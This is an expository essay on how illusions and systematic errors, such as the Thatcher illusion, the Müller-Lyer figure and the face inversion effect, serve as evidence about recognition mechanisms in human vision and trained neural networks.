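# Illusions and systematic errors as evidence of how people and neural networks recognise what they see

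## Why study a recognition system through its mistakes?

The Thatcher illusion is an effect in human face perception that the psychologist Peter Thompson reported in 1980, using a photograph of Margaret Thatcher. The eyes and mouth are upside down while the rest of the face is upright, and the result looks grotesque. When the viewer turns the whole picture over, it looks like an ordinary upside-down face. *Peter Thompson's "Thatcher Illusion"* (Bach) offers an online version that the reader can rotate. The features are the same in both positions, so the difference must come from how the viewer's visual system handles them. What does that system rely on in an upright face that it cannot or does not use in an upside-down one?

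Recognition is the step from an image to a conclusion about what it shows, such as that there is a face, that the face is Thatcher's, or that the animal on the sofa is a cat. A system draws this conclusion from cues, which are measurable properties of the image such as outline, texture or contrast. People use contrast, for instance, when judging the sex of a face. Scientific American's *Illusions Unmask Our "Face Sense"* describes two pictures that the psychologist Richard Russell made from one androgynous face. People see a woman in the picture where the eyes and mouth contrast more with the skin, and a man in the other.

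A heuristic is a rule that relies on some cues or assumptions instead of solving the full problem, and it is right under usual conditions. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of people judging an object's distance partly by how sharp it looks. The rule has some validity because, within any one scene, farther objects do look less sharp. But it leads people to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and to underestimate them when the air is very clear.

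Those two errors are systematic failures, meaning they recur in a predictable direction whenever the input has a certain property. An illusion is a systematic failure of perception, in which what a person sees differs from what is there. Random errors can be removed by averaging, but systematic ones can't. If someone guesses the distance to the same tower fifty times, averaging the guesses removes the scatter but not the error caused by haze, because haze shifts the average itself.

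A systematic failure also differs from a plain limit. If a photograph is so blurred that two people's faces produce the same image, no method could tell them apart, so failing to do so is not evidence for one method over another. The British psychologist Richard Gregory treats mist as such a limit in *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (1997), where he lists it as a loss of information that may increase uncertainty and produce ambiguity. But limits and systematic failures can occur together. Haze removes information, and a viewer who lacks that information could in principle judge an object to be either nearer or farther than it is. People err towards "farther", and the direction of this error suggests that they use a heuristic.

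Correct answers are much weaker evidence than mistakes. For example, a system might sort pictures into cats and dogs using two cues, outline $s$ and texture $t$, each worth +1 for cat and −1 for dog. It answers "cat" when $as + bt$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. In ordinary photographs outline and texture agree, so $s = t$, the score is $(a+b)s$, and every system with $a + b > 0$ gets every picture right. A system that uses only outline ($a=1, b=0$) therefore gives the same answers as one that uses only texture ($a=0, b=1$). But if a picture shows a cat's outline filled with a dog's texture, the score is $a - b$, so the first system answers "cat" and the second answers "dog".

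### How the idea developed

The usual starting point is the German physiologist and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, whose handbook of physiological optics was first published in full in 1867 (Patton, 2018, *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology*). The posthumous third edition of the *Handbuch der Physiologischen Optik* (Helmholtz, 1910) gives the general rule that people see whatever objects would have to be present to make the same impression on the nerves under normal conditions. For example, someone who presses on the outer corner of an eyeball sees a light in the direction of the nose, even if they know the finger is causing it. Light that reaches that part of the retina normally comes from the nose side, so the viewer sees a source there. On this account the eye and its nerves are working properly, and the error lies in how their signals are interpreted.

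Helmholtz called such interpretations unconscious inferences. In his 1878 speech *The Facts of Perception*, he compared them to a logical argument in which the major premise is a rule formed by many past experiences that the person no longer remembers, and the minor premise is a new sense impression. By then he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference" because Schopenhauer and his followers had attached it to an idea he thought obscure and unjustified.

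One observation in the *Handbuch* closely resembles the Thatcher face. Helmholtz found that distant walkers seem to hop and sway strangely when seen through an astronomical telescope, which turns the image upside down. Small movements that nobody notices in an upright walker become easy to see, which he attributed to the sight being unfamiliar. But the character of the gait, whether light or heavy, dignified or graceful, becomes harder to make out.

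Gregory adopted Helmholtz's view of perception as inference and looked for ways to test particular inferences. In *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, he asks whether systematic errors can be clues to how the brain works out which objects an image represents. He first limits the question to errors of interpretation. This excludes the bent appearance of a stick in water, which occurs because the water bends the light, and after-images, which come from a retina that strong light has adapted.

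Gregory's main example is the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines are equal but the one with outward-pointing fins at its ends looks longer than the one with inward-pointing fins. He rejects an old explanation based on eye movements because such distortions persist in after-images and in images that an optical device holds still on the retina. He prefers a suggestion from 1896 that the fins act as perspective. The outward fins match the inside corner of a room, which is farther away than the walls on either side of it, and the inward fins match the near corner of a building. The image of an object in the eye shrinks with distance, so the brain normally compensates by scaling distant things up. On a flat page nothing has shrunk with distance, so this scaling produces an error.

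Gregory and Linda Townes tested this on twenty observers, who viewed the figures with one eye as they glowed in the dark, so that no paper surface was visible. The observers matched a movable light to the apparent distance of the shaft and of the fin tips. Without the background, the figures looked like real corners. The researchers also measured the length error for the same figures on ordinary textured paper, which looked flat there. Across fin angles, apparent depth and length error correlated at above 0.9. This is good evidence for a link, though perhaps weaker than such a high correlation suggests, because both quantities change with the angle of the fins, and any other cause that also grew with the angle would correlate with depth too.

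Similar-looking errors can also have different causes. In the café wall pattern, offset rows of dark and light tiles seem to form long wedges, so the pattern distorts shape much as the Müller-Lyer figure distorts length. Yet the pattern contains no perspective, and the illusion disappears when the mortar lines are brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. Gregory therefore attributes it to early visual signals and not to any assumption about objects. He later held that illusions provide evidence about the rules of vision only once somebody has explained and classified them.

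The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the argument without reference to vision. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) points out that systems with very different insides can serve the same goal, as birds and aeroplanes do, or weight-driven and battery-driven clocks. While such a system copes well, its behaviour mostly reflects the task. A bridge in normal service is just a smooth, level surface for vehicles, and only overloading it reveals the physical properties of its materials. Even then, a demanding environment reveals mainly the parts of the inside that limit performance. The bridge is also an imperfect analogy for Gregory's illusions, because overload pushes a structure past its capacity, whereas a Müller-Lyer figure is very simple and the visual system that misjudges it is working normally.

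Tversky and Kahneman used errors to study judgement. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) recalled that their collaboration grew out of a conversation about errors after a seminar in 1969. In one experiment they gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds for any sketch should differ between the two conditions by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)^2$, or about 5.4. The two groups of participants gave essentially the same answers. Tversky and Kahneman inferred that people were judging how well the sketch fitted a stereotype and ignoring the proportions.

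Two further results strengthen the inference. When participants were given no sketch, they used the proportions correctly, so they had understood them. When they were given a sketch written to contain no information about the person's profession, their answer moved to 50 per cent, whichever proportions they had heard. A habit of asking "does this sound like an engineer?" would produce that pattern, whereas carelessness about numbers would not.

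In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) compared studying errors of judgement with using illusions to understand normal perception and studying forgetting to understand memory. They also warned that an answer that contradicts the facts is not always an error of judgement, because the participant may have misunderstood the question or the investigator may have misread the reply.

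### What a trained vision network is

A neural network for vision is a long calculation that turns an image into an answer. The image enters as numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours, so a modest picture 224 pixels on a side is already about 150,000 numbers. These pass through a series of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and in the commonest designs outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

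$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the unit's activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. In a convolutional network, each early unit receives only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. A filter that responds to a vertical edge therefore responds to it anywhere in the image. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer. Many newer networks, called transformers, replace the filters with an operation that combines information from distant patches directly, but they also have layers, weights and activations.

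The network's weights start out random. A training program runs labelled images through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Face networks are typically trained on millions of faces from the internet, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and are now reliably more accurate than most people at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In the basic procedure, the labels specify the answers but not which cues to use, so if texture alone is enough to get the training labels right, nothing pushes the weights towards using outline.

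Bach links this to the Thatcher illusion, arguing that people read expressions best in the orientation in which they mostly see faces, and that artificial networks likewise work only within the range their training covered. This seems a reasonable first guess about where failures will occur, but it is too strong because accuracy often falls gradually outside that range. It also does not predict which wrong answer a system will give.

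The pattern of activations that an image produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the image. With $n$ units it is a list of $n$ numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. The distance between two images $x$ and $y$ is then the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(y)\big)^2}$$

In a layer with three units, two photographs of one person might produce the lists (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1), while a stranger's photograph produces (0, 3, 1). The first two are 1 apart, and the stranger's is about 3.6 from the first and 2.8 from the second. A face-matching system can work this way, answering "same person" whenever the distance is below a threshold. Some researchers instead use the angle between the two lists, which ignores their overall size. Raw distances from different layers or networks are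 not directly comparable because the scales differ, so comparisons usually rely on ratios or rankings.

In the cat-and-dog example, anyone who knew $a$ and $b$ would know which cue the system used, because the system received ready-made cues. A real network receives pixels, so its owner can inspect every weight and may still not know which cues it uses. An outline, for example, is a relation among thousands of pixels. Many units may respond to parts of it, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. The weights also have no fixed positions. If two units in a layer are swapped, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives exactly the same answer to every image, so a plain layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings.

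With a network's weights, researchers can compute its answer to any image, then change a part of the network and run the same image again. Nobody can do this with a human brain at anything like the same precision. But there are far too many parts and images to try without some idea of which cue to look for, and systematic failures are one of the better sources of such ideas.

### Detecting a face, identifying a person, categorising an object

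"Recognition" can mean different tasks. Detection is deciding whether an image contains a face, and often where. It depends on what faces have in common, above all the layout of eyes above nose above mouth. Identification is deciding whose face it is, which depends on the differences among faces that all share that layout. It also requires tolerating changes in how one person looks from one photograph to the next. Object categorisation is deciding what kind of thing is present, such as a cat or a kettle, which mostly requires ignoring the differences between one cat and another.

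Different recognition tasks favour different representations. A network that only has to label objects could represent all human faces in much the same way, while a network that identifies people has to distinguish each person's face from the others. One network may well make an error that the other doesn't, even if both have the same number of layers and units.

People can detect a face without being able to identify it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes some patients with prosopagnosia, a deficit in recognising faces, who can point to the features of a face and estimate its age but cannot tell whose it is. Electrical recordings from the scalp are consistent with this. About 170 milliseconds after a face appears, a response generally occurs whether or not the viewer knows the person. Researchers have tentatively linked a later response, at around 250 milliseconds, to visual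 knowledge of the particular individual.

People can recognise someone they know in very poor images, but they often make mistakes when matching two good photographs of a stranger, and passport officers are typically no better at this than anyone else. Networks beat most people at matching strangers' faces. It is unclear how they would compare with people who know the faces, so the claim that they are "better than humans at face recognition" has support only for unfamiliar faces.

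The Thatcher illusion does not fit neatly under any of these tasks. Someone looking at the upside-down picture detects a face and may well name the politician, but misses the grotesque expression. A network that outputs only names or object labels has no output for "grotesque", so testing the illusion in such a network requires another measure, such as the distance between its representations of the normal and the altered face.

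## When does a failure count as evidence of mechanism?

A failure is evidence about a mechanism when rival mechanisms would have failed differently. The cat-and-dog example distinguished the two systems with a cue-conflict image, in which two cues that normally agree point to different answers.

Real recognisers are noisy, so one answer rarely settles much. The strength of a whole set of answers is their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting them if account A is true divided by the probability of getting them if account B is true:

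$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{answers} \mid A)}{P(\text{answers} \mid B)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after seeing the answers equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose recogniser A follows shape on a cue-conflict image with probability 0.9 and recogniser B does so with probability 0.1, following texture otherwise. An unknown recogniser sees 20 such images and follows shape on 16 of them. Each shape answer multiplies the ratio by 9 and each texture answer divides it by 9, so

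$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.9^{16} \times 0.1^{4}}{0.1^{16} \times 0.9^{4}} = 9^{12} \approx 280 \text{ billion}$$

A thousand ordinary photographs would leave the ratio at 1 if A and B are equally accurate on them.

This huge ratio shows that B is a terrible account of these answers, but it shows much less about whether A is a good one. Even a recogniser that tosses a coin beats B by more than 14 billion to one. A third recogniser, C, which follows shape with probability 0.8, fits the same answers slightly better than A, by about 2.4 to one, so the data don't settle the choice between A and C. If C produced the answers, it would take about a hundred images to favour it over A by 100 to one, whereas about three images are typically enough to separate A from B by that margin.

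The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If the 20 images come from five outlines, each filled with four textures, and the answer depends only on the outline, then there are only five independent tests. A result of four out of five gives a ratio of $9^3$, or 729.

### Conditions for a sound inference

The error must first be systematic. If a recogniser gets many cue-conflict images wrong in no consistent direction, it may just be guessing at random.

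Somebody should also have predicted the direction of the error. Almost any account predicts that a recogniser will do worse on strange pictures, so finding that it does is weak evidence. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical disc surrounded by small ones. A common explanation is that the visual system exaggerates size contrast, which predicts that viewers will underestimate the first disc's size and overestimate the second's. But *In defence of empirical reductionism*, a preprint about how scientists explain illusions, points out that viewers underestimate the disc's size in most situations, and it favours an explanation based on interactions between nearby contours. Comparing the two discs only with each other would have hidden this, so the experimenter has to compare each disc's perceived size with its true size.

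A control condition should then show that the system can do the task when the conflict is absent. A recogniser that classifies conflict images by their texture might give texture more weight than shape, or it might be unable to recognise outlines at all. Testing it on outlines filled with plain grey shows which is true. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the condition without personality sketches served as this control. Controls also help distinguish performance from competence, in the psychologist Chaz Firestone's terms, because a system can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

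The investigator should list the rival explanations before looking at the data. A likelihood ratio compares only the explanations included in it, and it is easy to find a cue that fits after the fact. If an investigator tests 20 irrelevant cues at a 1-in-20 significance threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

Meeting all these conditions can show that a system relies on a cue without showing where in the system this happens. *In defence of empirical reductionism* notes that an illusion measurement depends on everything from the optics of the eye to the decision and the button press, and concludes that explanations naming a single place in the brain are extremely implausible.

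### Inferring normal function from damage

Neuropsychologists make a similar inference from dissociations, in which brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate mechanisms because the impaired task may be harder. For example, some people with prosopagnosia can estimate a face's age but can't say whose it is, perhaps because identification needs more of the same processing.

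A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech but not understanding it, while damage to Wernicke's area does the reverse. If understanding speech were simply the harder task, damage to Broca's area should have impaired it too.

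Caramazza (1986), in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, considered when such patterns justify conclusions about healthy people. As Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, summarise the argument, it needs four assumptions:

- The mind consists of separable components (functional modularity).
- Local brain damage can impair one component and leave others intact (anatomical modularity).
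- Everyone has roughly the same components (universality).
- Damage impairs or removes components but does not create substantially new ones (transparency, or subtractivity).

Transparency faces a challenge specific to this field, because brains change after a stroke. Most readers recognise written words using a region on the left side of the brain. When a stroke damages it, brain scans often show more activity in the matching region on the right. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that this does not by itself violate transparency, because the same function may have moved or the patient may be relying on an existing, weaker pathway. The extra activity might even be harmful. In one experiment on patients with language loss, disrupting such a region with magnetic pulses improved their speech. But patients who have recovered some language and then have a second stroke on the right side often lose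 it again, so the region seems to have been helping them.

Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, judges that all four assumptions are still defensible. Others think the inference is weaker. Farah argued that the undamaged parts probably do not, in general, work as they did before. Their behaviour can change even without any reorganisation, because a part that used to receive signals from the damaged area now receives different ones.

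Chater and Ganis (1991) went further and concluded that a double dissociation implies little about the structure of the underlying system. Backup strategies show how this could be true. A house might have a gas boiler that needs an electric pump and a gas oven that needs an electric spark. In a power cut, the heating stops, but the cook can light the oven with a match. If the gas fails, cooking stops, but an electric heater can warm the house. An observer who saw only these two failures might conclude that heating runs on electricity and cooking on gas, although each normally needs both gas and electricity.

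Double dissociations can also be used more narrowly, to test whether a single process underlies two measures. If both measures rise with one underlying quantity, no change can raise one and lower the other. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains that this test requires knowing whether each measure rises or falls with the underlying quantity. If one of them might fall as the quantity rises, a single process could move the two measures in opposite directions.

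Illusions avoid some of these difficulties because the system that makes the error is undamaged. Inferences from them still assume universality, at least when a researcher averages over observers. A trained network with fixed weights cannot reorganise when a researcher removes some of its units, but Farah's worry still applies, because later layers then receive patterns of activity that may never have occurred in training. The kind of damage also matters. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes a model of two memory disorders in which cutting connections weakened the network's representations and adding noise to the weights distorted them.

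### Errors as best estimates

A systematic error can also come from a system that is doing as well as it can. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) argued this for a set of errors in how people see moving patterns. Their main example is a rhombus moving horizontally. People see a thin, high-contrast rhombus move horizontally. At low contrast, the same thin rhombus seems to move diagonally, whereas a fat one still seems to move horizontally.

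Any visual system that sees a straight edge through a small window can detect only the edge's motion at right angles to itself, so each edge is compatible with a whole line of possible velocities. Researchers had proposed three rules for combining edges. One picks the only velocity compatible with all of them, another averages the right-angle motions, and the third follows a distinctive point such as a corner. For the thin rhombus, averaging gives diagonal motion and the other two give horizontal motion, so no single rule fits what people see at both contrasts. An account in which the visual system switches rules depending on contrast and shape would fit the data, but it would do little to predict what people see in a new pattern.

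Weiss and colleagues replaced the rules with two assumptions, that measurements of the image are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. The best estimate is then the velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ that makes this sum smallest:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum \left(I_x v_x + I_y v_y + I_t\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}\left(v_x^2 + v_y^2\right)$$

Here $I_x$ and $I_y$ are how steeply brightness changes across the image at each point, and $I_t$ is how fast it changes over time. The first term is large when a velocity fits the measurements badly, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The second term is large when the velocity is high, and a small $\sigma_p$ means a strong expectation that motion is slow.

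For a striped pattern moving at speed $v$ along one dimension, the solution is

$$v^* = v\,\frac{E}{E + k}, \qquad E = \sum I_x^2, \quad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_p^2}$$

If $E$ is nine times $k$, the estimate is 90 per cent of the true speed. Cutting the contrast to a third divides $E$ by nine, and the estimate drops to 50 per cent. People do generally see low-contrast patterns as slower, and Weiss and colleagues note that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

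The same calculation explains the rhombus. Suppose the two pairs of sides of a thin rhombus differ in direction by 10 degrees. With plausible invented values for noise and contrast, the estimated direction of motion is 2 degrees from horizontal at high contrast and 44 degrees from horizontal at a tenth of that contrast. Because the sides are nearly parallel, many velocities fit both pairs almost equally well when the measurements are poor, and the slowest of these are diagonal. If the sides differ by 60 degrees, far fewer velocities fit, and the estimate at the same low contrast is only 3 degrees from horizontal.

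The researchers tested this on three people, who each saw low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat and used a computer mouse to indicate the perceived direction of motion. This direction shifted gradually towards horizontal as the shape got fatter, as the model predicted. This is better evidence than the fit alone suggests, because no value of the model's one free parameter, the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\sigma_p$, could have made it predict more accurate perception for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. The model also reproduced the direction of several errors in older experiments. However, the researchers adjusted the parameter by hand for each experiment, and the simple version did not exactly match how perceived speed depends on contrast.

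On this reading, an error reveals what the visual system assumes about the world. A crude rule, such as averaging the edges, would be a flaw that a better system could drop. But if slow motion is more common, expecting it improves estimates on average, even though it causes errors on faster objects. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) treats "flying carpet" pictures similarly. In these pictures, an object on the ground appears to float because viewers mistake a dark patch that happens to line up with it for its shadow.

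An explanation of this kind is only as strong as the evidence for its assumption, since almost any error is optimal under some assumption. Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, called the model's distribution of speeds an educated guess and recommended measuring such distributions in natural scenes. They also noted that the best answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. So an error might reflect a different mistake that the observer is especially keen to avoid, even if the observer's expectations are accurate.

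Later work has partly filled this gap. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) reviews a study that inferred people's expectations about the orientation of lines from their errors and compared them with measurements from photographs. The two distributions matched, with horizontal and vertical dominating both. This comparison is much harder for speed, because the motion of the image on the retina also depends on how people move their bodies, heads and eyes. One study did find a different expectation at the edge of vision, where moving forward makes most things stream outwards. Observers often saw stationary objects there as drifting outwards, which fits an expectation learned from experience.

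Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, dispute the idea that the illusions come from an expectation of slow motion. They trained a small convolutional network to judge the direction and speed of 64,000 short sequences made from photographs. All eight speeds were equally common, so the network could not learn that slow motion is more frequent. From the network and tests on people, they concluded that the illusions come from a learned association between speed and contrast, which are related in moving natural images.

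Both accounts predict that low-contrast patterns look slower, so this illusion alone gives a likelihood ratio near 1 between them. Distinguishing them requires cases where their predictions differ. Weiss and colleagues proposed testing their own account by checking whether people who underestimate low-contrast speeds more also make larger errors about direction. A positive result would support a common cause, but it would not show whether that cause is an expectation of slowness or a learned link with contrast.

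### Which level an error informs

In the 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system such as vision. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents the information and what steps it follows. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

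Two adding machines illustrate how errors bear on these levels. Both give 62 for 27 + 35, but one works in decimal and the other in binary. If each loses the carry from its rightmost column, the decimal machine gives 52 and the binary machine gives 60. The correct answer shows only that both machines add, while the wrong answers show that they use different algorithms, though not whether they are made of gears or transistors.

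The model of Weiss and colleagues is mainly at the computational level. They say it "does not specify a particular implementation", though they mention known types of motion-sensitive mechanism that could carry it out. So one can accept that the rhombus illusion is a best estimate under an expectation that motion is slow and still not know what steps the brain follows. A system could calculate the estimate from explicit probabilities, or it could respond to weak signals in a simple way that happens to give nearly the same answers. Testing whether a system uses such a heuristic therefore requires inputs for which the heuristic and the best estimate give different answers.

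### Is "illusion" a usable category?

Some vision scientists think the word "illusion" causes confusion. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that it has no coherent definition. The usual definition, a mismatch between what we perceive and what is really there, doesn't specify which "reality" to compare with. In the checker-shadow picture, a light square in shadow and a dark square outside it send the same amount of light to the eye, yet they look very different. Seeing them as different is an error if the standard is the amount of light, but correct if the standard is the checkerboard in the scene, where one square really is lighter.

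*What Are Visual Illusions?* (Todorović, 2020) reviews such criticisms and concludes that a suitably reformulated notion of illusion is still viable. As Rogers describes it, the proposal centres on cases where changing the context alters how an unchanged target looks. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the fins are the context and the line between them is the target. Rogers replies that "context" is a label and doesn't explain why the effect happens. That is fair, but the inference from errors doesn't depend on the label explaining the effect. The experimenter has to specify which quantity the observer is judging and how to measure it. In the Müller-Lyer figure, that quantity is the length of a line on a page.

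Oliver Braddick, another vision scientist, objected in 2018 to putting such different effects in one category, since a good theory of the Müller-Lyer figure might not help explain colour contrast. His objection is a reason not to expect one theory to explain all illusions, but it doesn't weaken an inference from a particular illusion to its mechanism. Gregory had already separated the café wall from the Müller-Lyer figure on similar grounds.

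Rogers raises a more serious objection using the Ames room, which has a slanted far wall but, from one peephole, sends the eye the same pattern of light as an ordinary rectangular room. No system could tell the two apart from that light, so anything that sees ordinary rooms as rectangular must see this one as rectangular too. Rogers concludes that the Ames room reveals nothing that an ordinary room would not. This seems right, because every account that explains normal vision makes the same prediction about the Ames room, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

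The Ames room is informative when its cues conflict. When two people of equal height stand in the far corners, the more distant one looks shrunken, which suggests that viewers judge size relative to the room and give less weight to how tall people usually are. Rogers unexpectedly found that even when people look with both eyes, and so receive information about the room's true shape, they still see the shape suggested by the perspective. Results like this can distinguish one account of depth perception from another.

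Another complaint is that many illusions use impoverished stimuli, such as thin lines on a blank page or a few glowing discs in a dark room. People unsurprisingly make mistakes without the information they normally use, and those mistakes may reveal little about everyday vision. But in natural scenes the cues usually agree, so rival accounts usually make the same predictions. Experimenters have to give up some realism to separate the accounts. They can compensate by checking that the account that best fits the illusion also explains ordinary performance. Shelton and Caramazza apply this standard to brain damage, preferring the theory that explains both normal performance and the ways it is impaired.

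The dispute about artificial stimuli raises again the view that illusions are errors on inputs outside a system's past experience, which is how Bach saw the Thatcher illusion. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes illusions of depth as the product of heuristics, which fits this view. The hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like a normal face, is an obvious candidate for such an error, since people rarely see faces from the inside.

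Unfamiliarity does not explain every error, though. People have plenty of experience of fog, but on Weiss and colleagues' account they would still misjudge speed in it, because an estimate that is best on average is wrong for unusually fast objects. More practice in the same surroundings should reduce errors that come from unfamiliarity, but not remove those that come from an accurate expectation, which should change only if the surroundings change.

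Seriès and Seitz review an experiment that made such a change. Participants judged the slant of ellipses, and at first they tended to see an ellipse as a circle tilted away from them. After long exposure to ellipses of random shapes, this bias shrank, and they relied less on the outline and more on the difference between the two eyes' views. This suggests they had learned how reliable the outline was as a cue. However, the experiment changed both how familiar the ellipses were and how often they occurred, so it does not fully separate the two explanations.

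## What do upside-down faces reveal?

Pachai, Sekuler and Bennett (2013) point out in *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours is Correlated with Face Identification* that a program that made the best possible use of the pixels would identify faces equally well upright or upside down. People do much worse with upside-down faces, but this might only mean they struggle with anything they usually see one way up.

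### Yin's experiment

The psychologist Robert Yin tested that possibility at MIT. His *Looking at Upside-Down Faces* (1969) compared faces with houses, aeroplanes and stick figures of men in motion, all of which people normally see upright. Twenty-six volunteers studied series of 40 pictures, seeing each picture for three seconds. Each series contained two kinds of picture. The volunteers then saw 24 pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new picture, and said which they had seen before. Each volunteer did half of the series with everything upright and half with everything upside down. The table gives the average number of errors out of 12 pairs, where guessing would produce six.

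| Material | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Men in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 |

Faces went from the easiest material to the hardest. This disproportionate loss is the face inversion effect.

Yin saw that inversion might have impaired recognition of faces the most because they were the easiest to recognise upright. A further experiment therefore compared line drawings of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume, which were easier than the faces. Turning the drawings upside down raised errors out of nine pairs from 1.35 to 2.69 for faces and from 0.48 to 0.78 for costumes. This supports Yin, though less strongly than it appears to from the raw counts. The gap is smaller in proportion, since errors doubled for faces and rose by about 60 per cent for costumes, and people made so few errors with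 the costumes that there was little room to see a difference.

*Gradual inversion costs as a function of rotation for face recognition* (Williams, Flombaum and Halberda, 2025) suggests the opposite, that inversion does more harm to kinds of picture that take longer to process. People searched a flickering display for the one picture that kept changing, and faces fitted the same pattern as scenes, animals and vehicles. This could explain Yin's costume result, where faces were the harder material, but not the first experiment, where faces were the easiest upright and still suffered most from inversion. Perhaps inversion affects faces unusually strongly when people have to remember them, but not when people only have to spot a change.

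Yin concluded that there were two factors, a general one for familiar objects with a usual orientation and a special one for faces. But Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why faces are and are not special*, found that dog experts show an inversion effect for dogs about as large as the one for faces. This suggests that the special factor may not be specific to faces but come from long practice at telling apart things that share a layout.

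Yin also asked the volunteers how they had tried to remember the pictures. For most kinds of picture they looked for a distinguishing feature, but for faces they mostly tried to keep a general impression. Nobody reported being able to do that with an upside-down face.

### The Thatcher illusion and the configural account

Thompson discovered the Thatcher illusion partly by accident. According to Hodder Education Magazines' *The Thatcher illusion*, Thompson was preparing a class, got posters of the prime minister from a local Conservative club, and cut out the eyes and mouth intending only to move them, but by chance they ended up rotated. The resulting two-page paper, Thompson's *Margaret Thatcher* (1980), suggested that the illusion might help show whether people recognise faces serially or in parallel, according to Futility Closet's *The Thatcher Effect* (2010).

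Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023) measured the illusion in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms* by asking 22 people to find the "Thatcherised" face among three. They were right 95.8 per cent of the time with upright faces and 51.0 per cent with upside-down ones. Guessing gives 33 per cent, so turning the faces upside down makes the change much harder to see but doesn't hide it completely.

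Psychologists have usually combined the inversion effect and the illusion into one argument:

1. Because all faces share a layout, telling people apart depends on finer differences, which include the shapes of the features and also their spacing and arrangement, known as configural information.
2. Inversion harms the recognition of faces more than that of houses, which people can often tell apart by one distinctive part. It must therefore damage something that matters more for faces.
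3. In a Thatcherised face, the eyes and mouth are themselves intact and only their relation to the rest of the face is wrong. Viewers tend to miss this when the picture is upside down, so inversion damages the perception of relations.
4. People still recognise some upside-down faces, so they must be using what remains, which is the separate features.

There are at least two alternatives to the third step. When the whole picture is upside down, the eyes and mouth are the right way up for the viewer, and Martinez-Conde argues in *Illusion of the Week* that the illusion occurs because they therefore look normal. This can't fully explain the illusion, because faces in which the eyes and mouth have only been shifted also look less odd upside down.

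The other rival explanation is shading. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so when an eye photographed under overhead light is flipped, its shadows make it look sunken. Experimenters tested this by flipping eyes and mouths from faces lit from below, so that their shading matched the rest of the face. Seventeen students compared these faces with ordinary Thatcherised ones, and picked the ordinary ones as more bizarre on 94 per cent of trials when the faces were upright and 60 per cent when they were upside down. The faces with corrected shading still looked less bizarre when turned over, but the drop was smaller than for the ordinary ones. The illusion therefore seems to come partly from shading and partly from relations within the face.

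The argument can also become circular. Lewis and Glenister (2003), in *A sideways look at configural encoding*, note that researchers disagree about what "configural" means, and propose a working definition of configural encoding as whatever inversion disrupts. This definition is useful for sorting results, but it makes the statement that inversion disrupts configural encoding true whatever any experiment finds. To make the argument testable, experimenters have to define configural information by what changes in the picture.

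### Does perception change abruptly as a face turns?

In *Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces*, Murray, Yong and Rhodes (2000) asked people to rate faces from 1 (normal) to 7 (bizarre) at angles from upright to upside down. Some faces were unaltered, some had altered components (whitened eyes and blackened teeth), and others had altered spatial relations, with the eyes and mouth either inverted or moved. Ratings rose linearly with rotation for the unaltered faces and those with altered components. For faces with altered spatial relations, ratings changed abruptly between 90 and 120 degrees.

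Many researchers treat such a jump as a sign that people switch from one process to another as a face turns from upright to upside down. If a single process just worked less and less well, performance should change gradually. With a switch, most of the change should occur around the angle where the second process takes over. The faces with altered components are a useful control because turning them through the same angles produced no jump.

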